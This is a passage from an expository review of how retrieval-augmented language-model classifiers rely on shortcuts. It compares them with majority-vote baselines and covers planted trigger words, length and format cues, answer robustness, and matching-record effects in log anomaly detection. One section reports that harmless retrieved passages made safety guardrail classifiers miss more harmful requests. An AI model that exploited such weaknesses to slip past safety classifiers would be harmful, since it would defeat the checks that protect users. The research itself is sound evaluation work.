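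On text, a majority vote among the labels of the retrieved examples recovers most of the benefit of retrieval. Mishra and colleagues compared this vote with Mistral-7B, using the same examples, on the two tasks where retrieval helped most. The vote alone achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that retrieval brought to the model. The language models scored higher than the vote in five of six comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.056. They gained most when the leading labels had similar support, but the vote did at least as well when all the examples had the same label.

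### The vote against four language models

*Beyond the Vote* makes this comparison on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues used 19 public datasets of table rows from areas such as healthcare, finance and software engineering. They tested four open models without further training: Gemma3-12B, Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. For each row, the model and a distance-weighted vote used the same eight neighbours.

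With the full store, the vote averaged 85.50% accuracy and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%, a difference well within the margin of error. The other three models were 1.93 to 3.53 points below the vote, and those differences were statistically significant. A larger store improved accuracy for the vote and all four models. With only 16 stored rows, the vote reached 72.81% and Gemma3-27B 72.73%, and the vote had the highest average at every size in between.

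The average hides a clear pattern in label consensus, the share of the eight neighbours with the most common label:

- **Four of eight:** Three of the four models beat the vote, with Gemma3-27B ahead by 3.60 points. Qwen3-8B was behind.
- **Five to seven of eight:** The vote beat every model. Its largest lead was 9.91 points, over Qwen3-8B at five of eight.
- **Eight of eight:** The differences were close to zero, since the models rarely departed from a unanimous vote.

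When the neighbours were evenly split, their distance from the row also affected the result. Wang and colleagues divided the rows into five bands by average distance from their neighbours. In the closest band, Gemma3-27B beat the vote by 8.1 points. All four models beat the vote in the middle band but trailed it by 1.6 to 9.8 points in the most distant one. So the models sometimes found useful information in the columns that the vote did not capture, but only when the neighbours were reasonably close. With five to seven matching labels, distance hardly mattered, and the vote beat the models in 58 of 60 comparisons.

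Wang and colleagues then tested other ways of selecting the examples, on two of the models and with fewer repetitions. In one test, they turned each row into text and retrieved neighbours with the text encoder Qwen3-Embedding-4B, as a typical dense retriever would. In another, they chose eight examples from the 32 nearest rows, balancing the labels as evenly as possible. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

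| Examples | Vote | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight nearest by column values | 85.75 | 84.19 | 82.59 |
| Eight nearest by text encoder | 69.89 | 68.51 | 58.39 |
| Eight with balanced labels | not tested | 76.70 | 72.01 |

The text encoder lowered the vote's and Gemma3-12B's scores by about 16 points each and Qwen3-8B's by 24. Neither model could make up for poor neighbours, even though both received every column of the input. The results here depended far more on which records the retriever selected than on whether a model or a vote interpreted them.

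Balancing the labels also lowered accuracy, on all 19 datasets for both models. Balancing keeps any one label from dominating the prompt, which might reduce copying, but it replaces close neighbours with more distant ones. It also removes information, since the mix of labels near an input is often good evidence about its class. The test can't separate these two effects.

Other changes to the set-up had little effect on the ranking. Across three example counts (4, 8 and 16) and seven store sizes, the vote had the highest average in 19 of 21 combinations. Writing the rows as sentences or adding rules derived from the training data helped Qwen3-8B, but not enough to beat the vote.

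### Similar accuracy from different answers

These results show that the models added little to the vote on average. Despite the similar accuracy, the detailed results suggest that the models were not computing a vote themselves. Averaged over the 19 datasets, Gemma3-27B corrected a mistake by the vote on about 3.2% of rows and made a mistake where the vote was right on about 3.4%. These differences nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy, but they mean that the two methods gave different answers on at least 6.6% of rows. On a diabetes dataset, Gemma3-12B disagreed with the vote on almost a third of the rows.

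The small gap between the vote and the best model also depends on which datasets are included. Gemma3-27B was about 6 points behind the vote on the diabetes data, and without that dataset it would have been slightly ahead on average. Some of the vote's success may also come from predicting the common class. On PC3, a set of software defect records, the vote's accuracy was 89.94% with 16 stored rows and 89.30% with the full store, which suggests that the neighbours added little information about individual rows. A classifier can get high accuracy this way and still be useless in practice, as an invoice checker would be if it called almost everything valid.

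Separate evidence suggests that models can predict labels well without knowing the rule behind them. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters 100 or 200 labelled examples of an artificial rule, enough to rule out every alternative. The models often predicted new labels accurately but failed to state the rule correctly, typically because they included irrelevant attributes. This is consistent with answering by resemblance but doesn't prove it, because a model may use a rule that it cannot put into words.

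The label-swapping experiments are better evidence of copying than any comparison of accuracy, because they show that changing the labels changes the answer. A vote over the retrieved labels is still a useful baseline for an audit, because if a classifier cannot beat it, the classifier's accuracy is no evidence that the language model does more than copy those labels.

All four models in *Beyond the Vote* answered without reasoning. Wang and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode and told every model to output only a single number. Bodner likewise took the gpt-6-luna chat model's answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters. A model that reasons before it answers could compare the new invoice with the nearly identical one and notice that the company has already paid, but these experiments did not allow that.

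## Format, wording and length as cues

The retrieved invoices as a group can still mislead a model that doesn't copy any single label. If the four invalid invoices happen to be longer than the four valid ones, the model may infer that long invoices are invalid. The copying effect requires a retrieved invoice that closely matches the new one, whereas an inferred rule can affect any new invoice.

### How examples suggest a rule

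Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of this inference. Suppose a model weights each candidate rule $h$ by how plausible it was at the start and how well it fits the eight examples:

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(h)\prod_{i=1}^{8} P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

Here $x_i$ is a retrieved invoice and $y_i$ is its label. An invoice might be invalid under one rule if nobody ordered the goods, and under another if the template is crude. If both rules fit all eight labels, the product is the same for both, so the examples do not change their relative weight. A model that gave the first rule nine times as much weight as the second before seeing the examples would still do so afterwards. More invoices that fit both rules wouldn't change this, but one genuine invoice on a crude template, labelled "valid", would rule out the second rule.

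*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured such starting preferences in two versions of GPT-3. Each prompt had 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. In the test texts, the two features predicted different labels, as in a positive restaurant review.

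The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions, both generally classified text by sentiment rather than by length, final punctuation or capital letters. On comments that might be toxic, neither had a clear preference. On tasks that compare two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to use surface features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used the intended feature.

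The labels 0 and 1 gave no hint of the task. Outside the sentiment data, meaningful label words made text-davinci-002 follow the intended feature 7.1 percentage points more often, and an instruction made it do so 12.2 points more often. An invoice checker whose prompt explains "valid" and "invalid" therefore has some protection. However, strong preferences persisted despite counterexamples, which the idealised picture doesn't predict. When Si and colleagues tried to make text-davinci-002 use the surface feature instead by adding examples that fit only that rule, the feature's use rose from 30.5% to just 51.6% of test cases.

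### Cues that arise by chance

A false rule can also fit the examples by coincidence. If a fair coin flip decides independently whether each of eight invoices has an irrelevant feature, there are $2^8 = 256$ equally likely patterns. Two of them separate the four valid invoices from the four invalid ones, which gives the 0.8% chance mentioned earlier.

More examples make such a coincidence much less likely. With $k$ examples split equally between two labels, the probability for one feature is $2/2^k$. The last column of the table gives the number of independent features needed for an even chance of at least one perfect match.

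| Examples | Chance that one feature separates the classes | Features needed for an even chance of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 8 | 0.8% | 89 |
| 16 | 0.003% | about 22,700 |

A cue with one exception might also mislead a model. Another 16 of the 256 patterns match seven of the eight labels, so the chance of at most one exception is 18/256, or 7%. Features that appear in far fewer or far more than half of invoices are less likely to separate the classes. If only a tenth of invoices have a feature, the chance of a perfect match falls to about 0.01%.

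The independence assumption also fails for real invoices. If the four invalid ones came from the same supplier, they probably share a template, a typical length and several stock phrases, so all these features correlate with the label. Doubling the number of examples then helps much less than the table suggests, because the new examples may come from that supplier too.

The calculation gives the chance that a false rule is available, but a model may not use it. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from fairly recent models, testing nine models up to GPT-5.2. In one task, a model read 26 statements about community A, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about community B, 9 of them favourable, then chose a teammate from one of the two. The share of favourable statements was the same for both,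 but the models mostly chose the community with more statements. In a similar task about companies, every model except two small open ones significantly favoured the larger company.

This is weak evidence of a false inference, because preferring the larger group can be reasonable. Someone who began with no view about either community and applied Bayes' rule would estimate that 67.9% of A's behaviour and 66.7% of B's is favourable. The task also had no labelled examples, so it doesn't show how these models would treat a coincidence among eight invoices.

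### Planted words, sentences and styles

*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) used planted cues to test six models from the GPT-2 and OPT families. The largest had 13 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The main tasks were judging the sentiment of film and product reviews and recognising offensive posts.

In the main tests, each prompt had four examples. The researchers added a trigger to the end of every example with one chosen label, such as every positive review. The trigger was a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added it to test texts with the other label. A model that had learned to associate the trigger with "positive", instead of judging the text, would get these texts wrong.

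Accuracy fell in every combination, in some cases to well below chance. With a one-word trigger, GPT-2 Large's accuracy on one set of film reviews dropped from 63.5% to 22.0%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model must often have been following the trigger. With a sentence as the trigger, OPT-13B's accuracy on another set fell from 96.0% to 62.3%.

Two controls support this explanation. Putting triggers only in the examples changed accuracy by less than 5 points in all but one combination, and putting them only in the test texts changed it by less than 4 points. The large drops therefore required the trigger in both places, which is direct evidence of what Song and colleagues call an acquired shortcut.

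Letter combinations, symbols, rare words, and text in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also worked as triggers. Style is the most realistic of these, since a real store might well contain one supplier's habitual phrasing but probably not a sentence that states a shortcut. Triggers in a fixed position had more effect than those in random positions, and triggers at the end of the text had the most.

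With eight examples, a trigger in one of them caused a larger drop than a trigger in all four with the chosen label. Choosing the examples that gave the best ordinary accuracy did not remove the effect. The coin-flip calculation therefore doesn't cover every risk, because a feature that occurs in only one retrieved invoice always appears with a single label.

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. Their results for the OPT models only partly support this. The table shows the drops in percentage points, averaged over the four classification datasets.

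| Model | One-word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The largest model was clearly the most vulnerable to a one-word trigger, but size made little difference when the trigger was a sentence. On product reviews, the trigger sentence harmed OPT-13B least. In a separate test, where the models had to pick out a film's director from a sentence, a one-word trigger caused a drop of 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 for the largest. Of the two GPT-2 models, the larger one lost more accuracy in every comparison, but the smaller one scored only 50% to 52% on the ordinary reviews, so it could barely do the task even without a misleading trigger.

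Later work is also divided. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) again found that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, with or without examples, and that asking them to reason step by step notably reduced this tendency.

### Length learned from examples

Length is a subtler cue than a planted sentence because every text has a length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether five open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters learn to use length as a cue from examples. All seven datasets had two classes, such as positive and negative, or paraphrase and non-paraphrase.

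Researchers filled each prompt with the eight longest texts of one class and the eight shortest of the other, and used prompts with randomly selected examples for comparison. They divided the test texts into six bands by length and measured each class's accuracy in each band. A model that had learned that long texts belong to class A should do well on long texts from A and badly on short ones. The results showed this pattern, most clearly on two datasets designed to be difficult.

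The bias generally appeared with about eight examples and grew stronger with more, up to the maximum of 32 tested. For Tang and colleagues' planted sentence, by contrast, the drop in accuracy generally shrank as they added examples, possibly because a strange sentence stands out in a single example, while a difference in length becomes apparent only over several texts.

On one dataset, the bias was still present when the classes' average lengths differed by only two or three words, and larger differences had larger effects. Among OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, model size had no consistent effect on the bias.

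Schoch and Ji also tested whether examples in the prompt could undo a length bias from training. They fine-tuned models on 200 examples with the same kind of length difference, then gave them 16 examples in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples counteracted the bias. Examples with the opposite length pattern did not restore balance, because the models picked up the new pattern.

Random sampling worked here, but a retriever doesn't sample at random, and even a random sample would carry the bias if most of the invalid invoices in the store were long. Length can also be relevant. A one-line bill for a large sum might deserve suspicion because it doesn't show what the company bought. The operator therefore has to decide whether length is evidence or an accident of how the company collected its invoices.

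### The same content in a different form

The cues in these experiments were associated with a label, but format and wording can change a model's answers even without such an association. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst wording of a prompt and 54.86% with the best. Part of the problem is that some prompts barely describe the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), minimal prompts often did no better than random guessing, while prompts with instructions gave consistent results. Tang and colleagues used minimal templates, so a full instruction might have reduced the effect of their triggers.

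The format of retrieved text can also affect performance. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, compared ordinary passages with the same facts split into JSON records. JSON lowered the score of GPT-4.1 models by 0.078 on multi-step questions, and switching from JSON to Markdown removed this drop. When GPT-4.1-mini had to label claims by judging them against evidence, JSON raised accuracy by 0.012. The screening tests used about 50 items per condition, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

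An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, therefore counted changes answer by answer. Their framework, SURE, starts with 1,000 factual questions and retrieves 100 Wikipedia passages for each. It then alters the passages in 13 ways, grouped into five classes:

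- **Style:** simpler or more complex language.
- **Source:** a paraphrase by a stronger language model or by the model under test.
- **Logic:** the sentences in reverse order, in random order, or in an order chosen by a language model.
- **Format:** JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown.
- **Metadata:** an added timestamp or web source.

To keep the meaning constant, SURE uses a language model to check that the old and new versions imply each other, and a text search to check that the new version still contains the correct answer if the original did. It discards pairs that fail either check.

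Let $Y$ be 1 if the model's output contains a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. With $y_i$ as the output before the change and $\hat{y}_i$ as the output after it, the comparison for each pair is

$$C_i = Y(y_i) - Y(\hat{y}_i)$$

The lose rate is the share of pairs where $C_i = 1$, meaning a right answer became wrong. The win rate is the share where $C_i = -1$, meaning a wrong answer became right. The robustness rate is the share where $C_i = 0$. Accuracy changes by the win rate minus the lose rate, so it can stay the same or rise even when some right answers become wrong.

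The main tests used Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows one change from each class. It covers questions the model could answer without retrieval and passages that contain the answer. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Change to the passage | Mistral: lost | Mistral: gained | Llama: lost | Llama: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler language | 7.33 | 7.67 | 7.79 | 9.18 |
| Paraphrase by a stronger model | 5.91 | 6.47 | 5.89 | 7.69 |
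| Sentences reversed | 5.44 | 5.22 | 5.06 | 4.12 |
| HTML format | 9.30 | 3.67 | 11.85 | 3.69 |
| Twitter as the source | 2.68 | 3.73 | 2.27 | 3.62 |

Simpler language raised Mistral's accuracy by only about 0.3 points, yet 15% of its answers switched between right and wrong. HTML caused the largest drop, lowering Llama's accuracy by about 8 points. Some changes raised accuracy, including Markdown for Llama. On passages without the answer, the robustness rate was usually well above 90%, but mainly because the models were wrong both before and after the change, so a high rate does not mean the answers were good.

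To test larger models, Yang and colleagues selected passage pairs on which both small models had changed their answers. Because of this selection, the test is useful for comparing models, but its percentages do not apply to ordinary passages. GPT-4o scored well overall, though its robustness rate was only 89% when the metadata named Twitter as the source. Among Qwen2.5 models, robustness generally rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for style, source and sentence order.

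Reasoning did not help here either. DeepSeek-V3's robustness rates ranged from 93.6% to 96.5% across the five classes, while those of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, ranged from 83.3% to 87.5%. The 2024 finding that step-by-step reasoning reduces shortcut use can still hold, because the tests measure different things and a model can avoid a misleading cue yet still vary its answers. The robustness rate also counts changes that would have occurred if the model had answered the same prompt twice. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026.

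The proposed remedy is to train on pairs of passages, one original and one altered. Each training case also includes a question, a right answer and a wrong answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give the right answer with either passage, while direct preference optimisation teaches it to prefer the right answer to the wrong one in both cases. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 30,000 samples with each method.

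On the selected Wikipedia pairs, fine-tuning and preference optimisation both raised robustness to changes of style from 10.0% to 96.5%. The low starting point exaggerates the benefit, since the test contains cases on which the untrained model had failed. Both methods also helped on a second test, which used different questions and web pages from Bing, but the gains were much smaller. Average robustness over the five classes rose from 92.4% to 94.1% with fine-tuning and to 96.0% with preference optimisation.

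SURE tests question answering, where a model has to find a short answer in a passage. Yang and colleagues warn that results from classification may not apply to such open-ended tasks. Results from question answering may not apply to classification either, so SURE's percentages do not predict how often an invoice checker would change its label. The format in SURE also isn't tied to any particular answer. HTML makes the answer harder to extract, whereas in a classifier's prompt it might accompany every "invalid" label and so suggest that HTML means "invalid".

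This way of counting can also be used for classifiers, and it suits an audit that swaps formats. With two labels, any change of label also changes whether the answer is right, so the robustness rate would equal the share of labels that stay the same. With three or more, a classifier could switch from one wrong label to another without affecting the rate.

### Harmless documents and safety verdicts

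In *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) directly measured label changes in five safety classifiers, which are language models that label a user's request or another model's response as safe or unsafe. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two GPT-oss models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

For the input checks, each classifier judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five related Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless and had no safety labels for the classifiers to copy. Adding them changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, with a range of 3% to 24% across classifiers. For the output checks, the classifiers judged about 54,000 responses with and without the passages in the request, keeping the response itself the same. Adding the passages changed 8.4% of these verdicts on average, with a range of 5% to 15%.

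A changed verdict can correct an earlier error or introduce a new one. The share of harmful requests that the classifiers missed rose by 7.3 percentage points, and 10.9% of verdicts changed. This implies that about 9.1% of requests went from "unsafe" to "safe" and 1.8% went the other way, so most of the changes on the input side were new errors. The researchers had no correct labels for the responses, so the 8.4% figure for output checks measures only inconsistency.

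The classifiers judged the same request or response both times, so these results show that they were sensitive to context. But adding passages changes the prompt's length, layout, vocabulary and subject matter at once, as well as whether it contains any retrieved text, which is related to the matching-record cue. Any of these could have changed a verdict, and the cause may differ between cases.

She and colleagues found that one passage had nearly as much effect as ten, so sheer length is probably not the main cause. Random passages also changed verdicts, so a related subject isn't necessary. For output checks, random passages changed 1.4 to 2.6 points fewer verdicts than related passages did in four of the five classifiers, but for input checks, two classifiers changed more verdicts with random passages. To identify the cue, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for example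 by changing only a passage's layout.

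## When finding a matching record decides the label

The matching-record cue is whether the store holds anything similar to the new invoice. It is most useful to a model when almost all the stored invoices are valid, because a close match then predicts "valid" regardless of the new invoice's contents.

In such a store, the cue is hard to tell apart from the copying effect, because the matching invoice would almost always be labeled "valid" too. Unlike copying, the matching-record cue would still work if the prompt left out the labels.

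Unless the developers set a minimum similarity, the retriever returns records even when none of them match the input. The model then has to infer from the retrieved texts that there is no match.

### Three mistakes a match can cause

If a model labels an invoice valid whenever it finds a matching record, it will accept invoices it should reject, such as a fraudulent one that uses a regular supplier's template.

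A model can also treat a missing match as proof of a fault and reject the first invoice from an honest new supplier. Testing it only on invoices that have a match would not reveal this flaw, because the model could still check those invoices carefully.

When the store contains records labelled as faulty, a model can take a match with one of them as proof that the new record has the same fault. Suppose a clerk marked an invoice for office chairs "invalid" because nobody had ordered them. The company later orders the same chairs from the same supplier, and the model rejects the valid invoice because it looks like the old one. This mistake overlaps with the copying effect because it depends on the matching record's label.

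### How the rule works and then fails

Suppose the checker receives 1,000 invoices, of which 900 are valid. The store holds a match for 95% of the valid invoices and 10% of the invalid ones. The suppliers then change their templates, and only 40% of valid invoices still have a match. Fraudsters keep imitating the old templates, so 90% of invalid invoices now have a match.

| Invoices | Match, before | No match, before | Match, after | No match, after |
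|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 855 | 45 | 360 | 540 |
| Invalid | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |

Before the change, the rule "match means valid, no match means invalid" labels 855 + 90 = 945 invoices correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%. Of the 865 matched invoices, 98.8% are valid. Labeling every invoice valid would give 90% accuracy, so the rule looks like a real improvement.

After the change, the rule gets only 370 invoices right (360 valid and 10 invalid), or 37%. It rejects 540 valid invoices and approves 90 of the 100 invalid ones. But 80% of the matched invoices it approves are still valid, so someone who checked only those might see a moderate decline in quality and miss how far accuracy has fallen.

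Bayes' rule in its odds form explains why the 80% is misleading:

$$\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{invalid}\mid\text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{invalid})}$$

The first factor on the right is 9 in both periods, because 900 invoices are valid and 100 are not. The second factor, which measures how a match changes those odds, falls from 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 to 0.40/0.90 = 0.44, so the odds for a matched invoice fall from 85.5 to 4. Odds of 4 mean that 80% of matched invoices are valid, compared with 90% of all invoices, so a match is now evidence that an invoice is invalid. If matches were equally common among valid and invalid invoices, they would carry no information, and 90% of matched invoices would be valid.

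### Log datasets where new messages are the faults

Computer log analysis is a real setting with the same structure. A log is a running record of short messages about what a system is doing, most of them routine. Programs generate the messages from templates that combine fixed wording with variable parts, such as a device number. The task is to label each message, or each sequence of messages, as normal or anomalous.

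*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examines six public datasets used to test anomaly detectors. It finds that most of the anomalies are not directly related to the order of events, and that simple methods can detect a high share of them. The paper's code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes a detector that stores the event types in a sample of normal logs and flags any type not in that sample. The detector uses no language model and no information about what messages mean.

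The repository gives results for two of the datasets. BGL comes from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer and has a label for each line. HDFS comes from a distributed file system and has a label for each sequence of events. For both, the detector learned from about 1% of the normal data. The table also includes a second method for HDFS, which compares the counts of each event type in a new sequence with those in normal sequences.

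| Dataset and method | Anomalies found (recall) | Flagged items that were anomalous (precision) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL, unseen event types | 99.95% | 98.6% | 0.993 |
| HDFS, unseen event types | 36.0% | 98.5% | 0.527 |
| HDFS, event counts | 99.0% | 92.4% | 0.956 |

On BGL, the detector missed only 166 of 348,698 anomalous lines and raised 4,912 false alarms on more than 4.3 million normal ones. Lines without a match were therefore almost always anomalous, and lines with one were almost always normal. On HDFS, an unseen event type was just as reliable a sign of a fault, but 64% of the anomalous sequences contained only familiar types, so a detector that treated a match as proof of normality would have missed all of them.

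The event counts work much better on HDFS because normal behaviour there is very repetitive. The repository's figures imply that two count patterns cover 71% of the normal sequences. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a random split of such data puts familiar behaviour on both sides. If one side were used as a retrieval-augmented classifier's store, most normal test inputs from the other side would have a match in it.

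Other supercomputer logs resemble BGL. According to *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025), more than 99% of the anomalies in the Thunderbird and Spirit logs are template anomalies, which a detector can recognise without looking at the surrounding events. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026), Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang used seven datasets to test a detector that counts unfamiliar terms, and concluded that detection in the supercomputer logs depends completely on finding new messages. On Liberty, one of these logs, the detector was nearly perfect when its reference data contained no anomalies.

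The same detector did not work on LO2Token, a dataset from a web service. The lines typical of failed runs there also appear in normal runs, only less often, so they had matches in the reference data. On the datasets where the detector otherwise did well, its performance fell to chance level when the reference data included anomalies, because the faults then had matches too.

Testing a classifier on its own training data can also make it look more skilled than it is. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) used DeepLog, an older neural network trained on normal sequences, as a baseline for language models. DeepLog's F1 was 0.913 when it was first tested on normal sequences from its training data, but 0.698 on normal sequences it had not seen. The higher score came partly from recognising particular records, even though DeepLog has no retriever and stores what it learned in its weights.

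### EnrichLog and the value of past entries

The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes two language-model classifiers, RAGLog and RAPID, that find known normal sequences similar to a new log and judge the log by comparing it with them. This design is reasonable, but it lets the model treat any close match as a sign that the log is normal.

*Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (Peng, Chathoth and Lee, 2025) introduces EnrichLog, which labels single log entries without further training and stores more than normal logs. To fill the store, a language model first condenses the dataset's documentation into a short summary. A parser then groups past entries by template, and a selector picks representative ones for each template and label. The language model receives each selected entry with its correct label and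 writes a short explanation of why it is normal or anomalous. The store holds these explanations and a sample of past entries with their labels.

To label a new entry, the system retrieves the most relevant explanations and past entries and adds them to the model's prompt. In a two-step version, the system first gives the model the entry alone and retrieves only if the model doesn't confidently label it normal. Peng and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 entries from each of four supercomputer datasets.

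Retrieval helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Without it, Gemma-3-4B found every anomaly in the BGL sample, but only 8.7% of the entries it flagged were anomalous, which implies it flagged about 91% of the normal entries. With EnrichLog, both precision and recall were 99.4%. The model seems to have used the stored records to identify which alarming messages were routine on that machine. An engineer would use past records similarly, but a rule that treats any match with a normal entry as proof of normality would produce the same improvement.

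The unseen-event detector, which uses no language model, does about as well on BGL as EnrichLog. Peng and colleagues report an F1 of 0.992 for EnrichLog with Mistral-7B on the full BGL test set of more than 900,000 lines, compared with 0.993 for the simple detector in the repository. The comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different splits and different reference data. But all five baselines for EnrichLog used language models, so they don't show how well simple matching would do. A near-perfect score on BGL is therefore poor evidence that EnrichLog classifies messages by their meaning.

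For another test, Peng and colleagues selected 5,181 BGL entries whose templates had produced both normal and anomalous messages, so that finding the same template in the store would not be enough to determine the label. The table shows the results in percent. The RAGLog results come from their reimplementation, and LogPrompt adds 100 fixed reference logs to the prompt.

| Method, with Mistral-7B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
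|---|---|---|---|
| EnrichLog, two-step | 92.8 | 91.4 | 92.1 |
| RAGLog | 66.0 | 100.0 | 79.5 |
| LogPrompt | 50.1 | 99.8 | 66.7 |

By these figures, RAGLog wrongly flagged about 45% of the normal entries and EnrichLog about 6%, so EnrichLog must have used something besides the existence of a matching template. It could have used the explanations, or the variable parts of a message might have led the retriever to a past entry with the right label, which the model could then copy. Comparing EnrichLog with a nearest-neighbour vote on these entries would help to distinguish these possibilities.

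Peng and colleagues tried four embedding models, and the choice usually made little difference. They infer that normal and anomalous logs tend to be very dissimilar, and they note that the retrieved logs generally share a structure or template with the new one. For most ordinary test entries, the nearest records therefore probably had the correct label already, which would have made those entries easy to classify.

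Peng and colleagues acknowledge that EnrichLog may retrieve irrelevant knowledge for a completely new kind of message and then misclassify it. Requiring a minimum similarity could keep irrelevant records out of the prompt, but the model would then have to classify the message without any retrieved records. Gemma-3-4B would usually label such a message anomalous, regardless of its content. A missing match could therefore lead to an "anomalous" label even if the model never treated the absence itself as evidence.

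They also warn that similar messages can differ in severity from one system to another. If a store combined records from several systems, the classifier might flag a routine message on one machine because it matched a labelled fault on another.

### How labelled incidents changed TriCalRAG's predictions

TriCalRAG, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues, retrieves whole incidents with their correct labels. Each incident is five consecutive log lines. The test uses 150 incidents from each of four datasets (BGL, HDFS, Thunderbird and OpenStack), half of them anomalous. The model receives the incident alone, with two fixed examples, or with the three most similar labelled incidents. The main tests covered Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, using three random samples of the data.

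Besides accuracy, Patel and colleagues measured the predicted-positive rate, the share of incidents the model labels anomalous. Since half the incidents are anomalous, they treated a rate below 15% or above 85% as a sign that the model was giving nearly the same answer every time. Without examples, Mistral-Small labeled 99.3% of BGL incidents and all OpenStack incidents anomalous. Its accuracy on these datasets was about 50%, no better than chance, although its F1 was at least 0.67. Labeling every incident anomalous would give an F1 of 0.67 on any balanced test.

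Retrieval made the predictions much more balanced. With retrieved incidents, the prediction rate stayed between 15% and 85% in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset, compared with two without examples. The fixed examples sometimes caused the opposite problem on HDFS and OpenStack, with rates as low as 1.6%. Retrieval also raised F1 to between 0.92 and 0.94 on BGL and to 0.88 or 0.89 on Thunderbird.

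Patel and colleagues repeated the comparison once with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B and once with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller commercial model. The first figure in each cell is the result without retrieval, and the second is the result with it.

| Dataset | Llama: called anomalous | Llama: F1 | Claude: called anomalous | Claude: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 91% → 60% | 0.71 → 0.91 | 92% → 57% | 0.70 → 0.94 |
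| HDFS | 39% → 53% | 0.46 → 0.57 | 11% → 24% | 0.26 → 0.34 |
| OpenStack | 16% → 41% | 0.22 → 0.62 | 18% → 17% | 0.22 → 0.34 |
| Thunderbird | 82% → 68% | 0.76 → 0.85 | 86% → 59% | 0.74 → 0.92 |

Without retrieval, both models called too many incidents anomalous on BGL and Thunderbird and too few on HDFS and OpenStack. Retrieval usually moved the share of incidents called anomalous closer to 50%, but Claude's share on OpenStack hardly changed. HDFS remained difficult for every model, probably in part because its labels apply to a whole block of data, and a five-line incident can contain only part of the evidence.

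A model might have a fixed preference for one label that retrieval offsets. To test this, Patel and colleagues read the label probabilities directly from the two main models and applied two standard corrections for such a preference. Before correction, 11 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset and prompt were outside the range, and none of those 11 used retrieval. After correction, 10 were outside it with one method and 12 with the other. Removing a fixed preference therefore did not reproduce the effect of retrieval, because that effect depends on the particular incident.

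Patel and colleagues suggest that the retrieved incidents show the model what an anomaly looks like in a given log format. But a model that repeated the labels of its retrieved incidents could also produce balanced predictions if the store was balanced. The store seems to have been balanced, because the researchers had to exclude each test incident from its own search results, which suggests that they retrieved from the same set they tested on. They did not rule out near-duplicates. They also did not report a nearest-neighbour vote on the same three retrieved incidents, which would be a useful comparison.

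In a balanced store, the existence of a match doesn't favour either class, so the most likely shortcut in TriCalRAG is to treat a match with a labelled incident as proof of the same label. The paper expects less balanced predictions for new incidents without a precedent, but it doesn't test these separately.

### Is there direct evidence of the cue?

No published study appears to have directly observed a retrieval-augmented classifier choosing a label based on whether the store held a record in a similar format. None seems to have tested whether graph-structured context, which presents entities and their relations instead of separate texts, would make this less likely.

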